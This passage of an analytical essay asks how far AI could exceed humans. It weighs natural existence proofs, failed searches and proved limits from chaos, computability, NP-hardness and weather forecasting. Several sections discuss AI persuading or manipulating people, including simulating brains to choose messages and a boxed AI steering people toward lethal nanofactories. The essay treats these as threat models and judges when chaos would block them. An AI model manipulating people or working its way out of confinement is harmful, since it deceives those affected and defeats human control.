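Evolution also acted on the listeners. People who were easily talked out of their food or into a dangerous fight would have left fewer children, so selection should have favoured resistance as well as persuasiveness. Bostrom and Sandberg mention that hosts and parasites have adapted to each other in this way. Such resistance makes it harder to tell how much more persuasive than people a machine could be. If people resist through a general suspicion of anyone who wants something from them, that suspicion should work against machines too. But if they rely on cues such as a shifty expression or a speaker's known history of lying, a machine might get past them because it has no face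 and no history they know.

Different values of *q* are therefore reasonable for different claims about persuasion. One claim is that a machine could far surpass the best human in a single conversation while knowing no more about the listener than the human does. Evolution might well have produced such a persuader, so *q* could be 0.8, which would reduce a starting estimate of 50% to 17%. Another is that a machine that has learned from a hundred million conversations could change more minds than any person. No brain has had that experience, so *q* can hardly exceed 0.05 and the estimate stays near 49%. Both estimates concern large advantages over the best human, and results from experiments on real listeners should replace them where these exist.

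Formal mathematics is at the other extreme. Bostrom and Sandberg use mathematical ability as an example of something people may value for more than its effect on reproductive fitness. Hunter-gatherers had no use for proofs about prime numbers, and any extra brain tissue for finding them would have used energy. Evolution probably would not have produced much better mathematicians even if it could easily have done so. The fact that no brain had proved the Riemann hypothesis was therefore very weak evidence that no machine would.

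Human mathematicians' failure to find a proof was stronger evidence than evolution's, because many of them had been looking for one since the nineteenth century and evolution never had. The same formula applies if *q* is the probability that they would have found a proof by then if one existed. A forecaster in 2025 who started from 50% and set *q* at 0.3 would have arrived at 41%.

Forecasting the weather a month ahead might have been useful to an animal. A bird that knew April's weather in March could choose a better time to migrate or lay eggs. But an animal senses only the air around it, and a forecast for a particular day weeks away depends on conditions over much of the planet. Evolution cannot build a network of satellites and weather stations. *q* is therefore close to zero, and the lack of a weather-forecasting animal is almost no evidence about whether a computer with worldwide measurements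 could do it. The reasons for doubt come from the physics of the atmosphere.

### Flight

Birds are the best-known existence proof in the history of technology, but many educated people doubted that humans would ever fly. In 1848 *Scientific American* called flying machines and perpetual motion "very old and unfortunate acquaintances", in an editorial that Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, has reprinted in part. The editorial did not dismiss flight altogether, and described its own possible design for a steam-driven, wrought-iron craft 40 feet long with four to twelve wings.

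The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a more careful case in *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901. He accepted that a mechanical copy of a bird would fly if it had the same weight and moved its wings in the same way. His doubts were about size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. By his reckoning, the engine's power would also increase less than eightfold.

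Newcomb found the same pattern in nature. Most flying animals are small insects, and the largest is the condor, which weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to take off after a large meal. He concluded that a machine able to carry even one person would require "some new metal or some new force". He expected the first successful flying machine to be the work of a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

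The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, in a machine made mostly of wood and cloth with a petrol engine. Newcomb's geometry was correct, but a wing's lift depends on speed as well as area. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so a machine of the same shape but twice the size can support itself by flying √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. It then needs about 8 × 1.4 ≈ 11 times the power, or 40% more per kilogram of aircraft. That is demanding for an engine, but engineers could achieve it without a new metal or force.

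Newcomb treated the condor, the largest bird he knew of, as a guide to how large a flying machine could be. Bostrom and Sandberg's questions would have made him more cautious. Birds fly on muscle, and evolution has no way to build a petrol engine. Evolution was unlikely to produce a flying animal that could carry a man, even if a machine could, so the condor's limits were weak evidence about machines. Newcomb did compare muscles with motors, but he thought muscles had the advantage because they are more flexible and respond at once to a brain.

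Newcomb also objected to the claim, which enthusiasts often made to sceptics, that science had already achieved so many wonders that nothing was impossible. He thought this was bad reasoning about "a wonder long sought and never found". His example was squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle. Mathematicians spent thousands of years on this and two similar problems, and eventually proved that all three were impossible by the methods they had been using.

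The same Bayesian argument applies to inventors as to evolution. A long, failed search is evidence that a task is impossible if the searchers would probably have succeeded had it been possible. For most of history, the people who strapped on wings had no engine, so they would have failed whether or not powered flight was possible. The length of the search made the evidence look stronger than it was. Only attempts with light engines were a fair test, and there had been few of those by 1901.

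### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor. Writers often cite Rutherford as an expert who wrongly called something impossible.

Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post that quotes the report in *The Times*, explains that Rutherford was discussing only experiments with a beam of protons from a new particle accelerator. A proton that caused a reaction could release much more energy than it carried, but he said that on average nobody could expect to gain energy "in this way", and he was right about proton beams. Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable printed in a New Zealand newspaper two days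 after the speech, left out that qualification and reported that experiments had shown the hope of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine.

Rutherford may not have believed his own public position. Backreaction describes the historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford knew neutrons might make nuclear power possible and deliberately played the prospect down because he feared a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise holds that he understood the atom's energy reserves better than anyone and feared their release before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. If so, his remark is poor evidence about how well experts judge what is possible.

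The proton beam failed as a source of power because one reaction did not set off another. The accelerator had to supply a new proton for every attempt, and most protons missed. In a chain reaction, each split nucleus releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. If *k* is 0.9, a thousand splittings lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction dies away. If *k* is 1, the reaction continues steadily without an outside beam. Leo Szilard thought of such a reaction in late 1933, but he knew of no element in which it would work. Five years later, physicists discovered that neutrons could split uranium. In 1939, even after that discovery, Fermi put the chance that it would lead to a chain reaction at about 10%.

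In 1933 nobody knew of a natural chain reaction of this kind, but there were natural examples of nuclear energy. Radioactive rocks release it slowly, and by 1920 astronomers suspected that the stars shine by turning hydrogen into helium. These examples showed that nature could release the energy inside a star, but not that anyone could release it in a laboratory, with a different reaction and at ordinary temperatures. Whether nuclear power had an existence proof in 1933 therefore depends on how narrowly one describes the task.

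After people had built nuclear reactors, they discovered that one had also formed naturally. According to Scientific American's *The Workings of an Ancient Nuclear Reactor*, a worker at a French nuclear fuel plant noticed in May 1972 that some uranium contained 0.717% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, instead of the usual 0.720%. The ore came from the Oklo deposit in Gabon, and further tests showed that part of the mine was short of about 200 kilograms of uranium-235. The missing uranium had undergone fission, the splitting of nuclei, some two billion years earlier. Gil (2018), in *Meet Oklo, the Earth's two-billion-year-old only known natural nuclear reactor*, explains that the deposits then held enough uranium-235 to start a reaction. They no longer do, because uranium-235 decays faster than the more common uranium-238.

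French specialists puzzled over the samples for weeks until someone remembered that the American scientists George Wetherill and Mark Inghram had suggested in 1953 that natural reactors might once have existed. Engineers had by then been running artificial reactors for more than a decade, so people knew that a reactor was possible before they found a natural one.

Oklo shows why *q* has to include the chance that people would know about a natural example. It is the probability that nature would produce an example, multiplied by the probability that somebody would have recognised it by now. A physicist in 1933 might have thought it 80% likely that nature would have made a reactor somewhere if reactors were possible, but the chance of having recognised one might have been only 1%. That would make *q* 0.008, so the lack of a known example would barely lower a 50% estimate that reactors were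 possible. Including the chance of recognition makes little difference for something like persuasion, because a person with far greater powers of persuasion would be hard to overlook. It matters more for processes that happen underground, inside cells or long ago.

### Molecular manufacturing

Opponents in a technical dispute sometimes disagree about what an existence proof covers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of nanotechnology in the 1980s, and Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Drexler had proposed *molecular assemblers*, devices that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. He expected that factories made of these devices could build almost anything,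 including more factories.

Smalley had argued that the mechanical fingers an assembler would need to control each atom would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release it. Drexler replied that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, don't need fingers. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, and a ribosome is the structure in a cell that builds proteins one link at a time. Both put molecules together precisely, and every living thing depends on them.

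Smalley agreed that a device like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and so cannot build anything that water would destroy. Living things have never made a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. If the assembler worked in water, it would be limited to roughly the materials of living bodies. If it worked without water, it would need chemistry that nobody knew how to do, and he asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

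Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Biology had inspired the idea, he wrote, but the design was mechanical. Computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and keeping them apart at all other times would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but seldom the desired one, and that a robot arm could probably control very few reactions reliably. Anything better, he argued, would have to resemble an enzyme and would need a liquid around it.

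The living cell is good evidence for part of Drexler's proposal. It shows that molecular machines can build other molecular machines, accurately enough to keep doing so for billions of years. It does not show that this can happen in a vacuum, or with diamond and metal in place of protein. Drexler's proposal therefore lost most of the cell's support when he dropped enzymes and water to avoid Smalley's objection.

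Smalley's list of materials is weaker than it looks, however. Bostrom and Sandberg name diamond, titanium and silicon chips as things that evolution could not build even if they would have been useful. The lack of an organism that grows titanium is therefore little evidence against machines that work with it, and factories already produce titanium. Cells have precise self-copying machinery made of protein, and industry makes metals and silicon in bulk, but Drexler's proposal required combining the two, and there was no example of that. Smalley's best argument, about chemical control, did not depend on the existence of living cells, and only detailed calculations or experiments could answer it.

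### Attempts that failed

Inventors have tried for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, which would do work forever without using up any source of energy. None has succeeded, and physicists explain the failures by the conservation of energy, the principle that energy can change form but never appear from nothing. Nature has no example either. This absence should count heavily, because food was scarce for most of our ancestors and most other animals. An organism that could live without food would have had an enormous advantage in any habitat at any time in the past three billion years. With a *q* of 0.95, the absence lowers an estimate of 50% to about 5%, even without the argument from physics.

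Cold fusion is a more awkward case. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, in a jar of heavy water with a palladium electrode. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Within weeks, other laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, and most found neither the extra heat nor the radiation that fusion should have produced.

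The Sun shows that fusion is possible, but its core is at about 15 million degrees, so it was no evidence that fusion could produce useful heat in a jar at room temperature. Bostrom and Sandberg's heuristic would not have added any reason for doubt, because no organism builds palladium electrodes and *q* is therefore tiny. Someone who started with an estimate of 50% would have kept it until the experiments failed. The heuristic can show when the lack of a natural example is a poor reason for doubt, but it doesn't identify any better reasons.

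### Why history gives no success rate

People's past rate of success at things that nature had not shown to be possible is hard to use as *p*, because it depends on how one counts. Among the cases here, the nuclear chain reaction succeeded, while perpetual motion and cold fusion failed, which suggests one success in three. Counting a failure for every inventor who tried to build a perpetual motion machine would bring the rate close to zero. Anyone who thinks that a flying condor is little evidence that a machine could carry a person would count flight as another success.

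Newcomb also thought that a wise person in 1801, asked to imagine the wonders of the coming century, would probably have predicted the flying machine but missed the railway, the telegraph and the telephone. No animal talks to another across an ocean, so no natural system had shown that long-distance telephony was possible, and hardly anyone tried to achieve it before the means were at hand. Counting such inventions would sharply raise the success rate. But they are a poor guide to goals that people have already chosen and failed to reach, such as forecasting the weather on a particular day next month, because people had no reason to list an invention as an ambition until somebody had seen how to make it.

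People also remember mistaken predictions of impossibility better than correct ones, which distorts the record. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* includes a 1903 *New York Times* editorial which suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. Lists of sceptics who were right are harder to find. Newcomb's article also ridiculed an expedition that Congress had sent to Texas to produce rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. He was right about that, but people don't remember that part of the article. During his exchange with Smalley, Drexler quoted Smalley's remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong. Such a rule is easy to believe for someone who has heard only of the famous mistakes.

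Even a complete record of what nature can do would not have told forecasters when to expect success. People had always watched birds fly, yet even those closest to building an aircraft could not tell how near they were. Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903. The nuclear chain reaction had no natural example then known, and it was achieved nine years after Rutherford's 1933 speech dismissing atomic power. Flight first required a light engine and a way to steer, and nuclear power required the discovery that neutrons split uranium.

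## Limits that can be proved

Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that squaring the circle is impossible, which repeated failed attempts had not shown. A proof is much better evidence of impossibility than a failed search or a missing natural example, because it covers every method that fits its assumptions. Lindemann's proof rules out only an exact construction with straightedge and compass, so someone with the same tools can still draw a square whose area matches the circle's to any desired accuracy.

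Several writers have used mathematical results about chaos and computation to argue that there are low limits on what even an extremely capable AI could do. Most of the mathematics is sound, and the main disagreement is about which real tasks it applies to.

### How chaos limits prediction

A *chaotic system* is one in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially with time. If someone measures the starting state with an error *d*, the error after time *t* is roughly

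error = *d* × e^(λ*t*)

Here e is about 2.718, and λ (lambda) is a number that describes how fast errors grow in that system. Let *D* be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the error equal to *D* and solving for the time gives

*T* = ln(*D*/*d*) / λ

*T* is the *predictability horizon* when *D* is the error at which a forecast becomes no better than the long-run average. If a user needs more accuracy, *D* is smaller and *T* is shorter.

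Because of the logarithm, even much better measurements extend the forecast only a little. Making *d* ten times smaller adds about 2.3/λ to the forecast time, however small *d* already is. In a system whose errors double every hour, measurements ten times better add about 3.3 hours, and measurements a million times better add only about 20 hours.

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could predict the future with certainty. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos would prevent any real intelligence from doing this. Even if exact knowledge of the present would be enough to predict the future exactly, approximate knowledge is not enough to predict the distant future even roughly. Their essay introduces an investigation of chaos by AI Impacts,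 a research group that studies the future of AI.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The investigation's main example is a simplified game of pinball from *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023). Three disks of radius *R* = 2 cm stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with gaps of *L* = 5 cm between them. The player launches the ball and wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

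A ball that arrives a distance *b* off-centre strikes the disk at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ. If the ball's path is wrong by a small distance d*b*, the angle is wrong by d*b*/(*R* cos θ), which is at least d*b*/*R*. The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the error in its new direction is twice as large. By the time the ball has travelled the 5 cm or more to the next disk, it is off course by at least

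2*L* × d*b*/*R* = (2 × 5/2) × d*b* = 5 d*b*

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows after 12 bounces to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre could miss the disk altogether. The same formula gives the number of bounces for other starting errors:

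| Initial error | Bounces before the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ m (about the width of a hair) | 3.4 |
| 10⁻⁶ m | 6.3 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (about the width of an atom) | 12.0 |
| 10⁻¹¹ m | 13.4 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 22.0 |

Tenfold better measurement buys about 1.4 more bounces, because ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as a fundamental limit on how precisely a pinball's position can be known. He cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. That limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre a second, the uncertainty principle allows an error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, although the vibration of atoms in the ball and the disks would probably keep anyone from getting near that. This starting error is ten million times smaller than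 Heninger's, but it raises the limit on prediction only from 12 bounces to about 22, so his conclusion hardly changes.

### Prediction and skill

Heninger concludes that any intelligence would face a low limit on its skill at pinball, whatever its computers and equipment. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares pinball with tic-tac-toe and chess. Tic-tac-toe leaves almost no room to improve on human play because most people already play it perfectly, while chess leaves plenty. On this view, pinball leaves little room because nobody can plan beyond a few bounces.

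The statistics of a chaotic system can stay predictable after its exact path no longer is. A casino can't predict where the next roulette ball will land, but it can predict very closely how many of the next million will land on red. Heninger and Johnson accept this, and think a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. They also describe cases where statistical prediction fails. In a *non-stationary* system, the proportions of different outcomes change unpredictably, as though someone kept tilting the roulette wheel. In a *multistable* system, they depend on how the system started. Chaos rules out exact predictions beyond the horizon, but forecasters have to work out for each system whether they can still estimate useful odds.

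Heninger also acknowledges that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, avoiding the parts of the board where the ball's motion is chaotic. Heninger sees this as typical of how people cope with chaos, and he is probably right. But he also argues that nobody can plan a consistently good strategy without predicting what will happen. The professionals have such a strategy, and it works because they rarely need the prediction that he shows to be impossible. His limit on predicting bounces between three disks still holds, but it doesn't imply a limit on pinball scores.

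The player in Heninger's calculation also acts only once, at the launch. Suppose instead that a machine can watch the ball and nudge it after every bounce, and that each correction leaves an error of 1 mm. The error grows to around 5 mm by the next disk, but the disk is 4 cm wide, so the ball still hits it and the machine can correct it again. The ball could continue for thousands of bounces without the machine ever predicting more than one or two ahead. The sensitivity that makes long predictions fail even makes the ball easier to steer, since a nudge of 0.2 mm moves it by 2.5 cm three bounces later.

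Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a version of this idea that Dyson attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann. In it, people would predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Control requires people to keep measuring the system, act before errors grow too large, and keep their access to it. AI Impacts gives the example of weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust their efforts every day. A limit on prediction therefore still applies to anyone who has to act once and then wait.

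### Chaos in the brain

AI Impacts extends the argument to persuasion. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions, and errors in predicting them typically grow by a factor of e in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even a copy as accurate as physics permits would soon behave differently from the original. In that case, an AI could not manipulate people by testing thousands of messages on simulations of them and sending the one that worked best. AI Impacts thinks it plausible that the limit on persuasion is fairly low, and suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing by humans.

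The argument does count against a plan that depends on predicting someone's exact words an hour from now. But persuasion rarely needs that much detail. A car dealer needs only a statistical prediction of which offer makes a sale more likely, and can change approach if the customer frowns. Human persuaders already succeed despite whatever chaos there is in their listeners' brains. Heninger and Johnson also acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or how much chaos in its parts affects behavior.

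Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a related argument that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, because long-term planning relies more on rules of thumb than on detailed prediction. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence helps less when the future is chaotic, but offers another explanation for the data. If a chief executive also needs charisma, the job may go to people who combine charisma with intelligence rather than to the most intelligent candidates. A machine might not face that trade-off. The data also describe only who holds each job, so they are weak evidence about how much better a more intelligent chief executive would do.

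### When exact knowledge is not enough

Perfect knowledge of the starting state would remove the limit that chaos places on prediction, but some other limits would remain. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, prove that a single ball on a specially shaped billiard table can imitate any computer program. The ball's position represents the contents of the program's memory, and its bounces off the walls carry out the program's steps. The ball reaches a certain part of the table only if the program eventually stops. Turing proved that no general method can determine whether every program stops, so no general method can determine whether the ball will reach that part for every such table and starting position.

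This limit is real but narrow. Some of the walls need infinitely many tiny ripples, which nobody could manufacture. The theorem also doesn't rule out predicting the outcome of a particular shot. And if the ball does reach the target, someone who follows it for long enough will find out.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram describes a more ordinary obstacle, which he calls *computational irreducibility*. A process is irreducible if finding its outcome takes as much computation as the process itself. Wolfram believes that such processes are common, and concludes that AI will never "solve science". This limit is weaker than a theorem because it relies on his general principle about the equivalence of computations, which is a hypothesis.

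He tested the idea on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples to predict the second half of each pattern from the first. It did well where the pattern was simple, but where the pattern was complicated it was often only roughly right and missed the details. Further training seemed unlikely to help much.

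The experiment used one small network, so it is weak evidence about what larger ones could learn. The network also couldn't use the easiest method, which is to run the automaton's rule. Wolfram notes that an AI that can run the rule will predict everything correctly, though this takes more computation. Irreducibility sets a minimum amount of work, but a fast computer may do that work long before a slow natural process finishes. Wolfram adds that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" where shortcuts exist, and that scientists have mostly studied those. He expects AI to help find more of them.

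In quantum chemistry, knowing the rules can still leave a calculation impractical. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave, so a computer could in principle use it to work out the properties of any material. But because electrons affect one another, the most direct method has to store a number for every combination of their positions. On a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, one electron has 10³ possible positions and *N* electrons have 10^(3*N*) combinations. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, so the computer would need to store 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

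That is the computing time for one method, and nobody has shown that every useful method must take as long. Chemists often use *density functional theory*, which replaces all those combinations with the overall density of electrons. The computing time then grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons. The practical versions are approximate, and for some properties they can be badly wrong. More accurate methods are slower. If the time grows with the fourth power and a calculation for 100 electrons takes 100 minutes, one for 10,000 electrons takes about 19,000 years. An AI may find better approximations, but the limit on this task is still unknown because nobody knows how accurate a method can be while running in a practical amount of time.

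### NP-hard problems

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class *NP* contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution fast. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, may take a long time to solve but only seconds to check (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that also belongs to NP is *NP-complete*.

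Nobody has published a proof that NP-hard problems lack fast methods, though most computer scientists believe that none exist. Whether they exist is the P versus NP question, which was still publicly open on 28 November 2026, according to Basu and Sabin. An NP-hardness proof therefore shows that one problem is at least as hard as many others, but the difficulty of those others is widely believed rather than proved.

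Even if the belief is correct, an NP-hard problem doesn't necessarily need exponential time. Many researchers had assumed that one standard NP-complete problem does, which is called the exponential-time hypothesis. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about the theory of computing.

Researchers have proved some problems hard without relying on such a belief, but the limits they prove can be modest. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the proofs concern the *permanent*, a quantity calculated from an *n* × *n* grid of numbers. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The best known method needs about 2ⁿ, far above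 the proven minimum, so a much faster method may still exist.

### Is persuasion NP-hard?

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, applies this theory to arguments. A persuader chooses which facts to report from a collection, and the listener updates by the ordinary rules of probability. The problem is to decide whether any selection would raise the listener's belief in a claim to at least some level *p*. Checking one selection is easy, but 30 facts allow about a billion selections and 50 allow about 10¹⁵. Wojtowicz argues that the problem is NP-complete. He thinks this helps explain why law and advertising employ so many skilled people, and why listeners accept arguments they could have put together from public information.

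The published proof contains a mistake. The proof starts from the *exact cover* problem, in which the solver must choose pieces that fill a shape without overlapping. Wojtowicz turns each piece into a fact and sets *p* at 1, so that the listener has to become certain. But every fact in his construction is consistent with the claim, so the persuader can report all of them without having to search. The proof wrongly assumes that if no point belongs to all the chosen pieces, then no two of them overlap. For example, no point belongs to all three of the pieces {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, but each pair overlaps.

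The theorem can still be proved with a different construction, in which each fact removes some of the listener's doubts but also slightly weakens the case for the claim. With suitable numbers and a *p* below 1, the persuader has to remove every doubt using as few facts as possible. This is the *set cover* problem, which is also NP-complete.

The repaired theorem still covers only part of what people mean by persuasion. It assumes a listener who reasons perfectly, and it leaves out flattery, repetition and lies. It concerns the hardest cases, and Wojtowicz grants that others are easy. For example, if each fact is a separate measurement and the claim is that the average is high, the persuader only has to report the highest measurements.

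The theorem applies equally to people and machines, so it gives no reason to think that the best human is near the ceiling. A machine that tries every selection and works a million times faster than a human team could handle only about 20 more facts, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Still, a lawyer who can find the best case from 50 facts could easily beat one who can manage only 30.

### Good answers to hard problems

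Gwern makes a similar point in reply to the argument from complexity theory that AI will never gain much over humans. He observes that the theorems usually concern a method that must find the exact best answer to every version of a problem, including the hardest. A machine can often be useful without finding the exact best answer, or without solving every version.

His best example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. The problem is NP-hard, and only 20 cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, a gap that a delivery company would have little reason to pay to close.

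People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow barcode tags on the floor. Gwern points out that chess and Go are computationally hard in the worst-case sense the sceptics have in mind, but machines already play both better than any human.

A commenter in *Complexity no bar to AI*, an online discussion of Gwern's essay, calls complexity theory a decent guide to how hard a task will be, especially when the result concerns approximate answers to average cases. *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI recently proved. Computer scientists had already worked out many of the conjecture's consequences, including limits on approximation. One such limit applies to choosing the fewest computers to monitor so that every link in a network has a monitored computer at one end. A simple method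 never chooses more than twice the minimum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a result noticeably closer to the minimum than that for every network is NP-hard.

This weakens Gwern's reply when someone needs a guarantee for every case, but a program may still do far better than twice the minimum on the networks people actually build. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the benefits people had hoped for from a proof that P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

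### Testing a proved limit

A forecaster can check whether an impossibility proof covers the task as stated, at the accuracy that matters, for a system that can act and take measurements. If it does, the probability that the task is possible (*p* in the earlier calculations) is zero, or close to zero if the proof relies on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. If it doesn't, the proof may be little reason to lower *p*.

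Approximation does not help in code-breaking, because a nearly correct key normally gives no sign that it is close. Basu and Sabin report that no AI has publicly broken a widely used modern code, though nobody has proved that these codes are secure. But the mathematics of a code applies to only one way of reading someone's messages. Gwern lists others that the US National Security Agency has used, including intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and stealing keys.

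AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, which eventually leads to nanofactories (factories made of molecular machines) that could kill everyone. Chaos is a good reason to dismiss this plan, because the plan requires an exact result from a single action. Chaos is a much weaker objection to a plan in which an AI exchanges messages with thousands of people for months and adjusts to their replies.

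The difficulty of quantum chemistry likewise applies to a machine that has to design a new battery material by calculation alone. But a company with a laboratory can use rough calculations to discard most candidates, then make and measure the rest.

Weather forecasting leaves less room for these workarounds. Forecasters can take better measurements but can't control the atmosphere, and a seasonal average can't replace a forecast for a particular day. Whether chaos rules out such a forecast 30 days ahead depends on how fast errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere grow.

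## Weather forecasts beyond two weeks

The two-week limit on weather forecasting began as an extrapolation. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the global atmosphere doubled about every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, and they judged that a forecast becomes worthless at about that point. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the limit to Charney's group, though people usually credit it to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz.

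A steady doubling time for errors doesn't by itself set a fixed limit on forecasts. By the formula for chaotic systems, measurements ten times better would add about 17 days to the forecast, and further improvements would add more. Lorenz argued for a fixed limit in 1969, proposing that errors in small features of the weather grow much faster than errors in large ones. An error in a thunderstorm grows within hours, spreads to the surrounding weather system, and eventually changes the pattern of winds across a continent.

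Suppose, for illustration, that errors take six days to spread from features 1,000 km across to the global pattern, three days from 500 km to 1,000 km, a day and a half from 250 km to 500 km, and so on. Errors would then reach the global pattern within 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 days, however small the features measured. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, as distinct from ordinary chaos, in which errors of every size grow at the same rate.

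Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms, and he later accepted that it was a poor guide to how many days ahead weather can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim summarise the findings of more realistic simulations since then. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend skill outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other researchers ran detailed simulations twice with tiny differences at the start, and the two runs stopped diverging after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, cancels some of the random errors and has extended detectable skill to about 23 days.

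Nobody can run the real atmosphere twice, so all of these limits depend on simulations getting the growth of errors right. The simulations are good evidence, but much weaker than a proof.

The two-week figure describes the large-scale pattern of the weather, which is easier to predict than the weather in one town. It comes from maps of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) gives much shorter limits for local rainfall (one to two days) and for the strength of a tropical cyclone that has reached its peak (one to three days).

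### Matching the weather with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. It repeats this step to produce longer forecasts. The snapshots came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast's developers had trained it on the years 1979 to 2015, and Vonich and Hakim tested it on 2020. For each forecast they followed the same procedure:

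1. Run GraphCast for two days and measure its error against what actually happened.
2. Work backwards through the network to calculate how a small change to each starting value would affect that error.
3. Adjust the starting values to reduce the error, and repeat up to 100 times.
4. Extend the forecast by three days and continue.

They did this for 732 forecasts, two for every day of the year, matching each one to the following 14 days of weather. The average error at day ten fell by 86%. Every forecast improved, by between 77% and 91%.

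Longer forecasts needed such fine adjustments that ordinary computer arithmetic, with about seven significant digits, was no longer precise enough. For 61 of the starting dates, Vonich and Hakim switched to more precise arithmetic and matched 32 days of weather. They scored these forecasts by *anomaly correlation*, which compares the predicted and actual departures from the average for that date. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and forecasters usually call a score of 0.6 or more useful. The forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and had statistically detectable skill for 33.

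These were *hindcasts*, forecasts of past events that test a method against a known outcome. Here the method also used the outcome to choose the starting state, and the whole 27.5 days fell within the 32 days of weather it used. In the 732 shorter runs, the matching stopped after day 14. Errors then began to grow at the usual pace and caught up with those of ordinary forecasts near day 30. This would be expected if the matching had put GraphCast close to the true weather on day 14 and the rest of the run was like a fresh forecast from that date.

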